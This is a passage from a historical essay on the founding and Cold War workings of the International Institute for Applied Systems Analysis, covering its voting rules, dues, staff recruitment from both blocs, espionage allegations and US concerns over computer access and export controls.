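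Under the Paris rule, the five newcomers' votes could not change any result. With seventeen members, a majority was nine, so a proposal backed by nine founders passed without the newcomers, and one backed by only eight founders failed even if all the newcomers supported it. The newcomers' votes could first have affected a result at eighteen members, when a majority rose to ten.

Under the four-fifths rule, any four of the newcomers could have blocked a decision. The East would have kept its veto at first, because with Hungary it had six votes and needed four. But each new member from outside the Soviet bloc would have weakened that veto, and at thirty members six votes would no longer have been enough. The Paris rule removed this risk by tying the veto to the founders. McDonald considers it critical that both blocs could be sure of keeping a veto as the institute grew. The rule also made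 it easier to admit new members, since the founders lost no control by admitting them.

McDonald's summary of the Paris draft does not make clear whether nine founders had to vote in favour or only had to take part. If taking part was enough, four founders could still have blocked a decision by staying away, but the newcomers' votes would have counted.

According to McDonald, the Council took nearly all its decisions by consensus and rarely needed the veto. The veto could still affect decisions, because a chairman who knows that four founders object has good reason to postpone or change a proposal before anyone votes, and the minutes will then record agreement. It was probably most useful before the institute existed, when each government had to explain at home why it was joining a body in which its rivals also had votes. Gvishiani could tell Moscow that the Western majority could never outvote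 the East.

### Who paid, and why the poorer members liked the formula

By 1970 the negotiators had also agreed on how to divide the cost. Of a planned total of $3 million, the United States and the Soviet Union would each pay one-third, and the other members would split the last third equally. The American share would be $1 million, well below the upper limit of $2.5 million a year that Kissinger had given Nixon in 1969.

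The smaller members' payments depended on how many of them there were. The planners then expected eight founding members, so six countries would have split the remaining $1 million and paid about $167,000 each. With twelve founders, ten countries would have paid $100,000 each, a tenth of what a superpower paid.

Levien gives a different ratio. He writes that the United States and the Soviet Union paid dues at one rate and all other members paid about a sixth of that. The formula produces exactly one-sixth for eight members. The most likely explanation is that the institute kept this ratio when it grew to twelve members and collected more money in total.

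The choice affected who gained from new members. The table shows both versions, assuming that each superpower went on paying $1 million.

| Members | Each smaller member's dues if they split a fixed $1 million | Total dues if each smaller member pays one-sixth of a superpower's dues |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $167,000 | $3.0 million |
| 12 | $100,000 | $3.7 million |
| 17 | $67,000 | $4.5 million |

If the smaller members had split a fixed sum, each new country would have lowered the others' dues without adding to the institute's income. With a fixed ratio, each new country brought in money for research. Growth also made the institute less dependent on its two largest payers. Each superpower would have supplied 33 per cent of the dues with eight members, 27 per cent with twelve and 22 per cent with seventeen. Even the smallest of these shares was a lot to lose, as the institute found when the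 American government stopped paying.

The negotiators considered charging members according to their ability to pay, measured by the size of each country's economy or its spending on science. Poland and East Germany would have been expected to pay less that way but preferred equal shares. According to the record McDonald cites, they valued the simple formula's clarity, symmetry and stability. A charge based on national income has to be recalculated as economies change, and someone has to decide whose statistics to trust, which would have been awkward between planned and market economies.

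East Germany probably had another reason. Under the chosen formula, it paid the same as West Germany and had the same single vote, and Soviet diplomats had been seeking this equal standing for it. A discount would have saved East Germany some money but marked it as a lesser member.

By Levien's ratio, the two superpowers each paid six times as much as Poland or Italy, but had one seat, like every other member, and no extra votes. They got to fill the two main posts, however.

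Dues rose over the first decade. The Soviet assessment for 1982 was $1.92 million, nearly twice the sum planned in 1970, though inflation accounts for some of the increase. The charter now allows other income too. IIASA's *Donations Policy* (2026) cites Article XII, Section 1(c) of the current text as the basis for accepting gifts from private individuals and companies.

### The cheques that needed two signatures

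In the first months, every cheque that the director, Raiffa, signed also needed the signature of Letov, a Soviet academician and one of his two deputies. This assured each side that the other was not spending money without its knowledge. But Letov was often in Moscow and Raiffa in Cambridge, Massachusetts, while the institute in Austria had to find staff, equipment and furniture quickly.

Raiffa got around the second-signature requirement by obtaining money from the Ford Foundation, with Bundy's help, for a discretionary fund that the director could spend alone. He used it for whatever the start-up required. Periodically he showed the Council what he had spent and asked it, if it agreed, to refill the fund from the institute's regular budget. According to McDonald, the Council always did.

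The fund let Raiffa spend at once and had the Council judge the expense afterwards. A countersignature has to come before the payment, so an absent deputy can hold up even a purchase that nobody opposes. If the Council had disapproved of an expense, it could have refused to refill the fund, and Ford's money would have run out. The Soviets therefore kept a check on Raiffa's spending, and over several rounds they could see that he was not abusing the fund. The arrangement depended on a private donor that both sides accepted and that was willing to bear the risk. Few new institutions have such a donor, and Raiffa had one because the man who had started the negotiations ran a foundation.

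Raiffa also tried to keep the administration light by staffing it with relative novices, though several of his advisers recommended against it. He expected experienced international officials to bring their procedures with them. McDonald writes that Raiffa never regretted the decision, though this appears to be Raiffa's own assessment.

Language could have caused a similar blockage. International bodies often work in several official languages, and then need interpreters for each meeting and translations of each document. Gvishiani's English-only ruling avoided the need for either. He explained that, in his experience, arguments about language had ruined more international initiatives than anything else. Whitehead remembered no discussion, and thought most of those present were too stunned to object before Gvishiani moved on to the agenda.

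The episode shows how much a chairman could do without a vote. Gvishiani's nationality also mattered, because an American who imposed English on the Soviet and French members would have seemed to be claiming a privilege, whereas Gvishiani, a Soviet, was giving one up. The decision put people who spoke English badly at a disadvantage.

### Weak member organizations

Raiffa and Levien were less successful with the national member organizations. They wanted each one to take a serious interest in the research, have influence with its government and scientists, and spread the institute's results at home. Some did better than others, but McDonald writes that as a group they fell far short of the two directors' hopes.

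Most member organizations depended on another body, often a finance ministry, for their dues. By 1977 the seventeen members and their funders made up 34 organizations, all of which believed they had some authority over the institute. An academy might care about scientific progress, while a finance ministry often wanted its own country to benefit in return for the money. A director could therefore satisfy the organization that sat on his Council and still lose the support of the one that paid its dues.

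The academies were not always suited to the work either. The Royal Society, which held the British membership, regularly complained that the institute published too little in the specialist journals its fellows respected. Research that combined several disciplines to solve a practical problem was hard to place in such journals. After Zuckerman's time, the society did little to help build the international teams this research required. Some later members created new organizations for the purpose, but these were often no better suited and tended to have less influence with the government and scientists.

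McDonald traces the weakness to the way the institute began. During the negotiations, founders such as Gvishiani, Handler and Zuckerman represented their countries' interests, worked out compromises and promoted the project to their own governments. They left all these tasks to the member organizations but gave little thought to whether an academy could perform them. Once the founders had gone, the director and his research leaders often had to publicize the results, raise extra money and build contacts in each country themselves.

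Levien responded by looking for supporters outside the member organizations. He got more institutions to work with the institute, reasoning that the more of them found it useful, the better he could balance the demands of the members and their funders. In 1979, with help from Gvishiani and the American T. Keith Glennan, he set up a programme through which American companies gave tax-free money to the National Academy of Sciences for research of interest to industry. It added to the institute's regular programme and made the institute better known among the companies. It did little for members in other countries because the money was American.

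McDonald advises future founders to build stronger national support from the start. One way to do this may be to give the membership to the body that pays for it. In 2020 IIASA listed government research-funding agencies as one of three types of member organization, alongside academies and autonomous organizations or committees. A funding agency doesn't have to persuade another body to pay for its membership, but it can also leave as soon as its own priorities change. The Netherlands had been a member since 1977, but its research-funding organization decided in 2019 to leave. IIASA reported that the Council thanked the organization and recorded its regret.

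## Recruiting scientists from both blocs and what they took home

### The director's choice and Moscow's lists

The director chose the researchers, but the charter guaranteed each member organization one place for a scholar from its list of nominees. This guarantee mattered less as the institute grew, covering about 14 of 50 staff places in 1974 but only about 17 of 100 in 1980. The staff totals are Rindzevičiūtė's and exclude the many scholars who came on short contracts.

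These rules did not require equal numbers from East and West. Levien lists "balanced research teams" from both blocs among the management decisions of the first decade, but McDonald gives no count of staff by nationality to show how close the institute came to that balance. In its first year, the group working on mathematical methods had only one Soviet among its seven scientists, although this was the subject the Soviets had wanted most.

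After about six months of intense debate, Raiffa and the Soviets agreed that the Soviet member organization would submit a list of candidates and he would choose from it. If he wanted nobody on the list, the organization could add more names but did not have to. Either side could therefore block an appointment, and the only consequence was that the position stayed unfilled.

By the end of Raiffa's term in 1975, the restricted list was gone, and he and Levien were starting to ask for particular people. McDonald attributes the change to former staff, who could recommend and assess colleagues at home, and to governments learning that weak scientists did not last in Laxenburg and brought little back.

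Rindzevičiūtė describes a less orderly process, in which invitations to Soviet scientists went through the State Committee for Science and Technology and the Academy of Sciences, where officials altered the lists to satisfy competing institutes. Raiffa found that the only reliable method was to mention names to Gvishiani in conversation, for instance on a walk in the woods. Gvishiani never said yes or no, but some of the names later appeared on the official lists. This let Gvishiani help Raiffa without being seen to take requests from an American.

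The scientists had little say in their recruitment. One told her that he knew of the institute from its publications but had never considered applying before the State Committee summoned him to join a research programme. In the early 1980s IIASA's leaders were still complaining that too many Soviet recruits were narrow specialists and that some spoke poor English, so not everyone in Moscow had learned the lesson McDonald describes.

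Even a government that wanted to send good people had to get their institutes to release them, and heads of research institutes everywhere disliked losing their best staff. Levien gave them a reason to agree by inviting them to Laxenburg to look for joint projects and to see what their own institutes could gain in foreign contacts, invitations and travel.

### Fixed terms and a single pay scale

Raiffa hired all researchers on fixed-term contracts. He doubted that good Westerners would take permanent posts in Austria, and each permanent Westerner would have needed a permanent Easterner to balance the appointment. He also could not judge in advance which Eastern candidates would do well. The Soviets wanted a minimum term of two years. After several of their own appointments went disastrously, Gvishiani accepted a shorter minimum. Short contracts made the nominee lists easier to accept, because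 a poor choice would soon leave.

Pay was a major issue in setting up the institute. The members eventually agreed on one scale for all staff, based on salaries in France, Italy and West Germany. This was more than scientists earned in Britain or Eastern Europe and less than they earned in America. Each member organization could supplement the pay of its own nationals. The National Academy of Sciences topped up selected American salaries from a fund financed by the National Science Foundation, and West Germany and Japan had similar schemes. The institute could therefore say that it paid everyone on the same terms, while the richer members paid extra to compete for people who had other job options.

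Eastern governments, by contrast, took part of their scientists' pay. One Soviet scientist told Rindzevičiūtė that he handed about half his salary to the Soviet embassy every month. Another remembered earning about $5,000 and giving up 70 per cent. The Polish Academy of Sciences also took up to 70 per cent from its scholars. Rindzevičiūtė regards the Soviet deductions as an informal way to recover some of the cost of membership, since IIASA was one of the few international bodies where the Soviet Union matched the American contribution in full.

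The deductions also reduced the contact that the institute existed to provide. The first of these scientists was humiliated by struggling to keep up with his Western colleagues' way of life, and Westerners recalled that the Soviets almost never joined them to ski or eat at restaurants. McDonald writes that an IIASA salary meant more money for Easterners, but he does not mention the deductions. His sources on this point were Gvishiani and Gvishiani's assistant Bykov, who had organized Soviet participation. They may still have been right, if even a third of an Austrian salary was worth more than a full salary in Moscow.

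### Why they came

Westerners came mainly for the research. George Dantzig, among the first to arrive, was a pioneer of linear programming, a mathematical method for making the best use of limited resources. Raiffa recalled that the economist Tjalling Koopmans came because Dantzig had promised to, that Dantzig was eager to work with another economist, Alan Manne, and that Manne would come if Koopmans did. Manne also wanted to ski in the Alps. All three then helped the ecologist C.S. Holling study forest pests, a subject quite new to them.

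Once a few well-known people had agreed to come, others followed more easily. The Max Planck Society recruited Wolf Häfele, who led the energy research, and several British specialists in operations research came for higher pay. Koopmans later gave a third of his Nobel Prize money to found a fellowship at IIASA in Dantzig's name. In the 1980s, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz chose the institute over Berkeley despite a significant pay cut. In a talk quoted by IIASA (2016), Raiffa said that by 1975 "we had a sparkling array of talent". He was judging his own recruits, but these names support his claim for the Western side.

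Raiffa also had to persuade the scientists' families to come. The Ford Foundation paid for a staff restaurant, tennis courts and an extension to the American International School in Vienna. Nearly all the scientists were men, and their wives formed a Women's Club whose members kept in touch after their husbands had left the institute.

Eastern scientists came for access and freedom as much as for money. They could use a growing library of Western research and copy whatever they liked, and one administrative staff member remembered that there was always a Soviet visitor at the photocopier. A fellowship was also prestigious at home. How free they felt depended partly on where they came from. A mathematician from the elite Steklov Institute in Moscow found the atmosphere much like the one there. A scientist from Akademgorodok, a purpose-built research town in Siberia, remembered that people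 often followed him when he visited colleagues in Vienna.

### The fear of defections

Eastern governments worried that good scientists would use a post at Laxenburg to defect. According to McDonald, this made recruiting difficult in some countries, including Czechoslovakia. Several Easterners did approach Raiffa about defecting, and he discouraged them. McDonald thinks defections would probably have ended the institute. Officials in Moscow who had always opposed it would have had proof that they were right, and Gvishiani would have had to defend a programme through which the country was losing scientists.

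Raiffa therefore made sure that Soviet researchers did not stay beyond their terms. Fixed contracts helped with this too, because they gave everyone a date to go home. The arrangement was less comfortable than IIASA's reputation for openness suggests, because the institute could keep offering Eastern scientists some freedom of movement only if they went back.

McDonald believes that the suspected Soviet intelligence officers on the staff were there mostly to watch their fellow citizens. One Soviet scientist felt free to invite foreign colleagues to his rented flat in Vienna. In 1985 he moved to a new compound for Soviet citizens, where he assumed his flat was bugged and turned up the radio when he had guests.

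Such precautions did not prevent friendships. The institute's computers were slow, so scientists from both blocs spent whole nights in the computer room, drinking beer while they waited for results. On Fridays in the 1980s they played a form of softball in the park. McDonald mentions lasting friendships and several marriages. Politics was harder to discuss, so people learned less about what their colleagues thought of their governments than about their work and character. A Polish scientist avoided talking about martial law in Poland (1981–1983), and his Russian colleagues advised him never to mention it.

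### The summer program

Holling believed that younger people were essential to the success of his project. He and Dantzig had brought some of their best students and junior colleagues, who did much of the work of carrying it through. In 1977 Levien began recruiting young researchers more regularly by starting the Young Scientists Summer Program, with ten participants. He wanted to introduce researchers to international and interdisciplinary work early in their careers and to find future staff among them.

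By 1998 the summer program had room for more than fifty participants. McDonald reports consistent praise from member organizations, outside reviewers and the participants themselves. IIASA says in its own history that it now attracts between 50 and 100 early-career researchers a year. A summer visit was also easier for a suspicious government or a reluctant head of department to approve than a contract of a year or more.

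It was the institute's only substantial success in training during its first decade. Many of the founders had wanted teaching alongside research, and the Eastern Europeans pressed for more teaching, but the institute gave nearly all its attention to research. Raiffa later listed this as one of the main things he would have done differently.

### Joint work that neither side would have done alone

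The institute's research is the firmest evidence that mixing staff from both blocs mattered. McDonald's main example is the work of James Vaupel, an American demographer, and Anatoli Yashin, a Russian mathematician. The institute had hired them for different projects, but they met there in 1981 and began to model populations made up of groups with different risks.

Averages for such populations can be misleading. Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 people have a 20 per cent chance of dying each year and the other half have a 5 per cent chance. The group's expected death rate in the first year is 12.5 per cent. After ten years about 54 of the frail people and 299 of the robust ones are left, and the yearly death rate has fallen to about 7 per cent. The group seems to have become healthier, although nobody's risk has changed. To avoid this mistake, a demographer needs a mathematical model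 of how the mixture changes over time.

Vaupel and Yashin wrote at least thirteen papers together at IIASA and kept collaborating long after they left. IIASA credits an American demographer and a Soviet mathematician of the 1980s, presumably these two, with making population forecasts more reliable.

Rindzevičiūtė also describes Brian Arthur, an economist who worked at the institute from 1977 to 1982. He noticed that his colleagues tended to buy either Volkswagens or Fiats and wondered whether they were copying one another. If each newcomer imitates earlier buyers, a few chance purchases at the start can leave one make dominating the market, whether or not it is the better car. Economists usually expected a market to reach the same equilibrium regardless of chance events along the way.

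To prove his point, Arthur needed the mathematics of random processes in which each step changes the odds of the next. By his own account, none of the American colleagues he asked could help. Two Ukrainian mathematicians who shared his office, Iurii Ermolev and Iurii Kaniovskii, worked out the mathematics using methods developed in Kyiv. The result became an influential theory of how economies get locked into particular technologies.

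In both cases the institute had recruited the scientists for other reasons, and they met by chance. The Eastern scientists supplied mathematics that their Western partner lacked, which supports Rindzevičiūtė's view that knowledge did not flow only from West to East. But these are only the two best-known successes, so they cannot show how often a staff from both blocs produced such work.

### Ideas that went back to the East

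Soviet scholars could also discuss subjects at IIASA that were difficult to raise at home. Nikolai Kondratieff, a Russian economist of the 1920s, studied about 140 years of prices, interest rates, trade and wages and concluded that economies rise and fall in waves of fifty years or more, in addition to the ordinary business cycle. Stalin condemned his theories in the 1930s. According to McDonald, Soviet scholars first discussed them publicly at an IIASA conference in 1983.

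The theory then returned to the Soviet Union as a game. Dennis and Donella Meadows, American specialists in computer models of the world economy, were at the institute in 1983 and 1984. They later designed a game in which managers run an industry through fifty simulated years and find that decisions sensible for each firm together produce a boom and a collapse. Dennis Meadows presented it in 1985 at a workshop in Almaty, in Soviet Kazakhstan, when such games were becoming very popular with managers in the Eastern bloc.

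Researchers often had to put sensitive ideas in technical language. A British risk researcher told Rindzevičiūtė that, before he went to Moscow, a Russian colleague warned him that if he talked about the sociology of science, "they will throw you in the Moscow river". The colleague advised him to talk instead about where best to site hazardous plants. Officials would accept that as a technical problem, and the discussion could still cover who bears the danger.

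Petr Aven's career is the clearest example of a route from IIASA to political office. In 1989 Stanislav Shatalin, one of Mikhail Gorbachev's main economic advisers, encouraged the institute to bring together economists and officials from both sides to consider how to reform the Soviet economy. Gorbachev used little of their work, but Boris Yeltsin used more of it. In November 1991 Yeltsin appointed Aven, who had worked on the project, as Russia's minister of foreign economic relations.

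Aven's career shows that the institute could put a reformer in touch with Western economists shortly before he entered government. It does not show that the project made him a reformer, or that Yeltsin chose him because of it. The project also took place at the end of the Cold War, when a Soviet adviser was asking for Western advice, so it is weak evidence of what contact could achieve while the governments were hostile to each other.

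### Did the institute change how governments thought?

McDonald is otherwise sure that IIASA succeeded as a bridge between East and West, but he found "little evidence" that the understanding individuals gained there systematically reached policymaking in any member country. He adds that some Westerners who saw the Soviet system in action thought worse of it than before. This damaging admission is more credible because McDonald was a member of the institute's staff.

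Rindzevičiūtė goes further. She argues that Soviet leaders took up systems analysis hoping to tighten control from the top, but to use it they had to create new research institutes, link computers, collect better data and let experts talk to foreigners. By the 1980s, many analysts had also come to stress uncertainty, the capacity of systems to regulate themselves, and the need for information to circulate freely. A state that kept its statistics secret and ruled by command could not easily accommodate these ideas, so, she argues, the technique its leaders had adopted to strengthen their system eventually "deeply challenged Soviet authoritarianism".

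Her best evidence is the Soviet counterpart to IIASA that Gvishiani set up in Moscow in June 1976, the All-Union Scientific Institute of Systems Research. It grew from 154 employees in 1977 to 685 in 1980, nearly seven times the staff at Laxenburg. Before 1976, Soviet systems researchers had met mainly in informal seminars or worked under the name of cybernetics. The new institute gave them an official home, regular Western visitors and, from 1985, joint workshops with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Institutes that employed some of Gorbachev's reform economists took part in these workshops.

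The two accounts are compatible. McDonald looked for lessons that passed from individuals into official decisions, while Rindzevičiūtė describes a slower change in what Soviet experts considered possible and respectable. Her claim is much harder to test. Soviet philosophers and engineers were holding seminars on systems by 1962, ten years before IIASA existed, so the institute gave their work standing but did not start it. The Moscow institute's archives are closed, so it is hard to establish what it advised and whether anyone listened. The Soviet economy was also failing, and that alone would have pushed the leadership towards reform. IIASA probably helped to form a group of Soviet experts who were used to Western methods and colleagues, but the claim that they weakened the system from within remains an interpretation.

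Some of her own material is evidence against this. She thinks it quite probable that travel to the West made senior Soviet scientists more loyal, because they experienced it as a reward for good service. Working together also did not always change minds about how a country should be run. A West German scholar at the institute objected to a Russian mathematician's planning model because it assumed a single decision-maker, whereas a democracy has many. The Russian replied that rational people would choose his model anyway and, when the German pointed out that people are often irrational, said that he did not model for fools.

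## Openness, espionage and export controls

Intelligence agencies had reason to be interested in an institute where Soviet and American researchers shared offices and computers. The founders expected this and tried to make IIASA a poor place to put a spy. They gave the director control of hiring, whereas governments had more say over appointments at Vienna's other international agencies. They also excluded confidential research so that there would be no secrets for a spy to report.

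### Nothing to steal

Raiffa carried openness further than the rules required. According to McDonald, he kept no confidential files as director and never locked his office. Over the years, staff suspected several colleagues from both East and West of working for intelligence services. Raiffa tolerated them, which dismayed American officials. Confronting a suspect would have meant accusing a member organization of sending a spy. Raiffa would also have had to collect evidence about his own staff, and those files would have been worth stealing.

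The openness policy meant that Raiffa could not safely write down anything that might harm a colleague, such as the names of the Easterners who had asked him about defecting. He presumably kept such matters to conversation, as he did when he suggested Soviet recruits to Gvishiani.

The director's control of hiring was a weaker defence. Raiffa could reject candidates on Moscow's lists, but he had little way of knowing which of them also worked for the KGB, the Soviet security service. McDonald claims only that the hiring rule "presumably" made it harder for a spy to get in.

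The institute had no secret documents to steal, but its openness did not protect its researchers' skills, their contacts or the computers they used. President Ronald Reagan was worried about these. In March 1982 he wrote to the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, to explain why the US government was ending its support. The letter is among the declassified papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *International Institute for Applied System Analysis* file. Reagan complained that the Soviets and Eastern Europeans had used the institute to reach Western scientists, techniques and data banks "beyond what normally would be approved on a bilateral basis" and had provided nothing comparable in return.

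None of this access had to involve secrets. The founders wanted Soviet managers to learn Western techniques, so the US government could not have prevented such learning without defeating one of the institute's purposes. In a bilateral exchange, American officials could decide which Soviet visitors to admit and what to show them, but under IIASA's hiring rule the director chose the researchers. This made it harder for the Soviet government to place a spy, but it also prevented the US government from turning a researcher away.

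### How publications escaped approval

The Eastern members and the Japanese at first insisted that the national member organizations approve publications in advance. This would probably have been slow, and it would have let officials suppress findings they disliked. The members settled instead for a disclaimer that each publication contained its authors' independent views. *IIASA's Gateway System and Experiments in Daily Operation* by Labadi (1981), for example, carries a notice on its title page that the views "do not necessarily represent those of the Institute or of its National Member Organizations".

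The disclaimer worked because it removed the main reason an academy would want to approve papers. An academy that approves a paper shares responsibility for it and may have to defend it to its own government. If the paper represents only its authors' views, the academy can disown it. Nobody has to negotiate the wording, and a member that dislikes the conclusions loses nothing by letting them appear.

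The authors had less protection. A Soviet economist still had to go home, where officials could hold his writings against him regardless of what was printed on the title page. This may be one reason researchers put sensitive ideas in technical language.

Open publication also cost the institute money. In April 1986 the American embassy in Vienna reported on IIASA's finances in a cable now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *(International Institute for Applied System Analysis) IIASA* file. The secretary of the Council had told embassy officers that companies were reluctant to pay for studies whose results they could not keep to themselves. He hoped to overcome this reluctance by having several firms in one industry share the cost of a project, starting with a study of European transport that Volvo, Renault, Peugeot and Daimler-Benz might help fund.

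### The Belozerov case

In 1981 the British weekly *Now!* reported in its final issue that Arkady Belozerov, a Soviet who was IIASA's secretary and responsible for its external relations, was involved in espionage concerning North Sea oil. This is the best-known spying allegation against a member of the staff, and it had nothing to do with the institute's research. Belozerov denied it. But after talking to Levien, then the director, he resigned at once and returned to the Soviet Union, saying that the allegation alone could damage the institute.

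Later that year a Norwegian, Svein Erling Haugan, published a book about his seven years as a double agent. Haugan ran a trade journal, the *Norwegian Oil Review*, and the KGB had approached him at an oil exhibition in 1974. He reported this to Norwegian counterintelligence, which told him to play along. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How Oslo's double agent left the KGB out in the cold*, he described how Arkady Beloserov took over as his contact in 1979 and met him in Vienna. Haugan taped some of his conversations with the KGB using a recorder sewn into his jacket. In one, Beloserov suggested that he could do "certain things for us" on visits to the United States.

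Neither this article nor Mosey's *Spy who outwitted — and outdrank — the K.G.B* mentions IIASA. The name, city, dates and interest in oil make it likely that Haugan's contact was the institute's secretary. However, Haugan said that Beloserov's English was so poor that he confused December 13 with December 30. That would have been a serious handicap for someone handling external relations at an institute that worked only in English. Haugan may have exaggerated, though, because he had a book to sell and enjoyed making the KGB look foolish.

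Both articles retell Haugan's story, so they do not corroborate each other. The Norwegian government's expulsion of three Soviet diplomats in April 1981 is better evidence. According to the Monitor, the three were KGB men who had helped to arrange the Vienna meetings. The expulsion supports Haugan's claim that the meetings took place, but it does not prove that Belozerov was guilty.

If he was the same man, he used his post as cover for spying elsewhere. The lack of secrets at Laxenburg could not have prevented this, because he wanted the post as a reason to live in Vienna and meet Westerners. Haugan's account also casts some doubt on the idea that spies ignore public information. Nearly everything Haugan sold came from specialist publications that anyone could buy. His first contact advised him to retype articles so that they would look original and sell for more. The KGB paid him about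 $13,000 in all.

The accusation did more harm than any information Haugan is known to have supplied. In his letter to Kreisky, Reagan cited a "recent espionage case" involving a Soviet staff member, almost certainly Belozerov. Reagan said it raised doubts about whether every member country's representatives respected the institute's open and scientific purpose. Belozerov had resigned to protect the institute, but because he left promptly for Moscow, nobody could test the charge.

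### Computers under embargo

The United States and its allies coordinated their export restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Computers were among the goods they controlled most closely, because the same machines could run a factory or help design a weapon. The Soviet computer industry was also far behind. According to von Braun's 1988 Swedish article *En svensk tiger inte alltid*, the Soviet Union introduced its first computers four or five years after the United States, but by the fourth generation the gap had grown to eight years.

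In May 1970 the Soviets hinted that they might make an exemption from the embargo a condition of joining, but they did not pursue it. The hint came in a "Confidential Annex" for Handler's eyes only.

Soviet scientists at IIASA may not have needed a formal exemption from Western export controls to use its computers. The embargo barred companies from shipping a computer to Moscow, and American re-export rules barred foreign buyers from passing one on. But a Soviet scientist in Laxenburg could use a Western computer without anyone moving it across a border. He could learn how to program it and what it could do, then take that knowledge home. A telephone line to another computer added to the problem by letting him use machines and databases outside Austria.

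The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), a briefing for members of Congress, describes recent disclosures by the CIA, which believed that Soviet and Eastern European intelligence services had acquired enough American technology to threaten national security. The CIA expected them to step up both legal and illegal efforts, and it put computer designs, hardware and software first on its list of their targets.

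### How far the data links reached

IIASA is known as a pioneer of computer links between East and West, though some accounts exaggerate what it did. scilog, a magazine of the Austrian Science Fund, claims that the "first transatlantic computer link" connected Moscow and Washington through the institute from 1973, but the technical history makes this very unlikely.

Monoskop's *IIASANET*, an online reference article based largely on the institute's own proceedings and later histories, gives a slower chronology. In September 1973 and October 1974 the institute held conferences with pioneers of computer networking, including the American Vint Cerf and the Soviet Victor Glushkov. It hoped to coordinate efforts to connect different networks and set standards. Nearly all the participants advised it to join existing networks instead.

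In early 1975, IIASA staff began experimental transmissions that briefly linked Laxenburg with one distant computer centre at a time, including centres in Moscow, Budapest, Warsaw, Paris and Edinburgh. The lines were slow, and in 1976 none of the connections was permanent yet. At a meeting in Budapest that April, 12 institutions, mostly in Eastern Europe, agreed to take an active part in a planned network.

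In July 1977 the institute held a four-day teleconference with groups in California, Poland and Soviet Ukraine. The Californians connected by satellite and the Poles by dial-up line, but messages to and from Kyiv went by telex, an older system for sending typed text. Soviet and American participants could therefore exchange messages through Laxenburg, but they had no continuous computer link.

By 1979, researchers at the institute could search databases at the European Space Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and reach North American research centres through Tymnet, a commercial network. Connections to the East were harder to make. According to one report, Austria had only two main dial-up lines to Eastern Europe, and telephone calls took up most of their capacity. The institute could not afford better lines, and the national telephone authorities had little interest in providing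 them. After 1979, the planned network no longer appeared in the technical literature as a working system.

Individual connections continued, and Labadi describes a Hungarian-made minicomputer, the TPA 70, that was handling some of the institute's remote connections in 1981. *History of IIASANET and IIASA Gateway 1973 1991*, by István Sebestyén, who worked at IIASA from 1978 to 1984, describes the first permanent computer network connections between Austria and other countries. Sebestyén took part in this work, but his claim is much narrower than a claim of a link between Moscow and Washington, and it fits the chronology.

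Von Braun claims, without naming a source, that the Soviets used IIASA to enter Western networks, including Tymnet and the European network Euronet, and copied valuable material from scientific databases. In 1981 the institute still had no connection to Euronet, although it may have acquired one later. Von Braun himself reports that Western experts thought the lines through Vienna were too poor for copying whole databases, but a user could still have searched for particular documents and printed them.

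Much of this searching was legal. An undated press article in the CIA's files reports that Soviet-bloc users broke no law by retrieving material from Western databases, but that defence officials were considering countermeasures anyway. They worried that a database could quickly produce what a researcher would need months to find in libraries. A collection of public documents could therefore be worth protecting even if no single document was.

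### Two readings of the classified record

McDonald found that people who knew the classified American record still disagreed about it in the 1990s. Some believed it clearly justified the government's refusal to support the institute, while others called it an embarrassment to the American intelligence services. McDonald did not try to settle this, because he was interested in what officials had believed at the time.

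In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed classified documents and concluded that it should stay in IIASA. A House committee that year left the final judgement on national security to Reagan but wrote that it was "not clear that all the evidence has been fully evaluated". The academy was not neutral, because it had an interest in keeping its membership, but its conclusion is hard to explain if the evidence of serious harm was overwhelming.

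Papers declassified since then show more clearly what worried the government. In 1986 the National Science Foundation wanted to contribute $500,000 to IIASA's research on subjects such as population ageing, environmental monitoring and methods of optimization. The State Department asked COMEX, an intelligence committee, to assess the plan. The department then drafted a letter for William Schneider, one of its under secretaries, summarizing the committee's concerns. The Soviets could exploit access to advanced American information and might find military uses for the proposed modelling work. They might also gain access to supercomputers and learn manufacturing techniques that the United States was trying to deny them. Given how IIASA worked, nobody there could refuse them this access.

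COMEX saw one possible benefit for the United States. Soviet mathematicians were strong in theory, so the Americans might learn something from them.

The summary mostly describes what the Soviets could do. It mentions earlier "abuses" without describing them, and the only specific incident in Reagan's letter is the espionage case. The government has withheld in full a memorandum of March 11, 1986 to Schneider about the grant, and has declassified only part of the CIA's *U.S. Participation in the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)* (1990).

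Based on the public evidence, the Soviets probably used IIASA to gain access to Western knowledge that Washington would have preferred to restrict, and one of their officials there was probably an intelligence officer. No public document shows that they obtained an American military secret through the institute. The two readings may therefore differ more over whether collecting open information counts as misuse than over what happened.

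### The security changes of the 1980s

The embassy in Vienna was less worried than COMEX. It cabled in April 1986 that the potential for illicit technology transfer appeared to have diminished, because the institute now controlled access to American data banks and its ageing computers were no longer an attractive target. The embassy had talked mainly to IIASA's managers, who wanted American money and so had reason to be reassuring. But embassy officers could also see the institute directly, while the summary of the COMEX assessment focuses on what the institute's organization and procedures would permit.

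Keeping its old computers made the institute less useful to its own researchers, though it reassured the Americans. Controlling the data banks was more promising because it let the institute restrict one sensitive service without closing its offices or guarding its research.

During the 1980s the institute also reconfigured its international computer connections. In 1989 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which by then held the American membership, arranged for two computer security experts from AT&T Bell Laboratories to inspect the institute. American rules on exporting and re-exporting its equipment became clearer, and IIASA adopted new procedures to meet the US government's concerns. That November, officials from several American agencies concluded that security was no longer a reason to stay out.

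McDonald learned that some of the institute's measures had helped change opinion in Washington, but he could not establish which ones. The inspection may have mattered less than its timing suggests. By February 1989, an American official was already saying that the Defense Department no longer sent "fifty folks" to argue against IIASA whenever it came up at a meeting. McDonald heard this second-hand from Peter de Janosi, who coordinated much of the lobbying for the institute that year. If the official's account is accurate, the opposition had faded before most of the events of 1989, including the fall of the Berlin Wall. Relations with Moscow had been improving for several years by then, and the institute's safeguards probably made it easier for officials to drop an objection they no longer felt strongly about.

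## How research topics were chosen and how good the work was

IIASA's charter directed it to the "problems of modern societies" (quoted in Busterud, 1977, *IIASA and the Policy Maker*), which could have covered almost any subject. In practice, a topic had to be civilian and matter to industrial countries in both blocs. Its results had to lie well in the future, and it had to avoid anything governments were negotiating. Researchers also had to be able to study it with public data. Rindzevičiūtė notes that the need for public data made work with Soviet partners harder, because the Soviet government tried to make as little data public as possible.

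### Methods, applications and something for everyone

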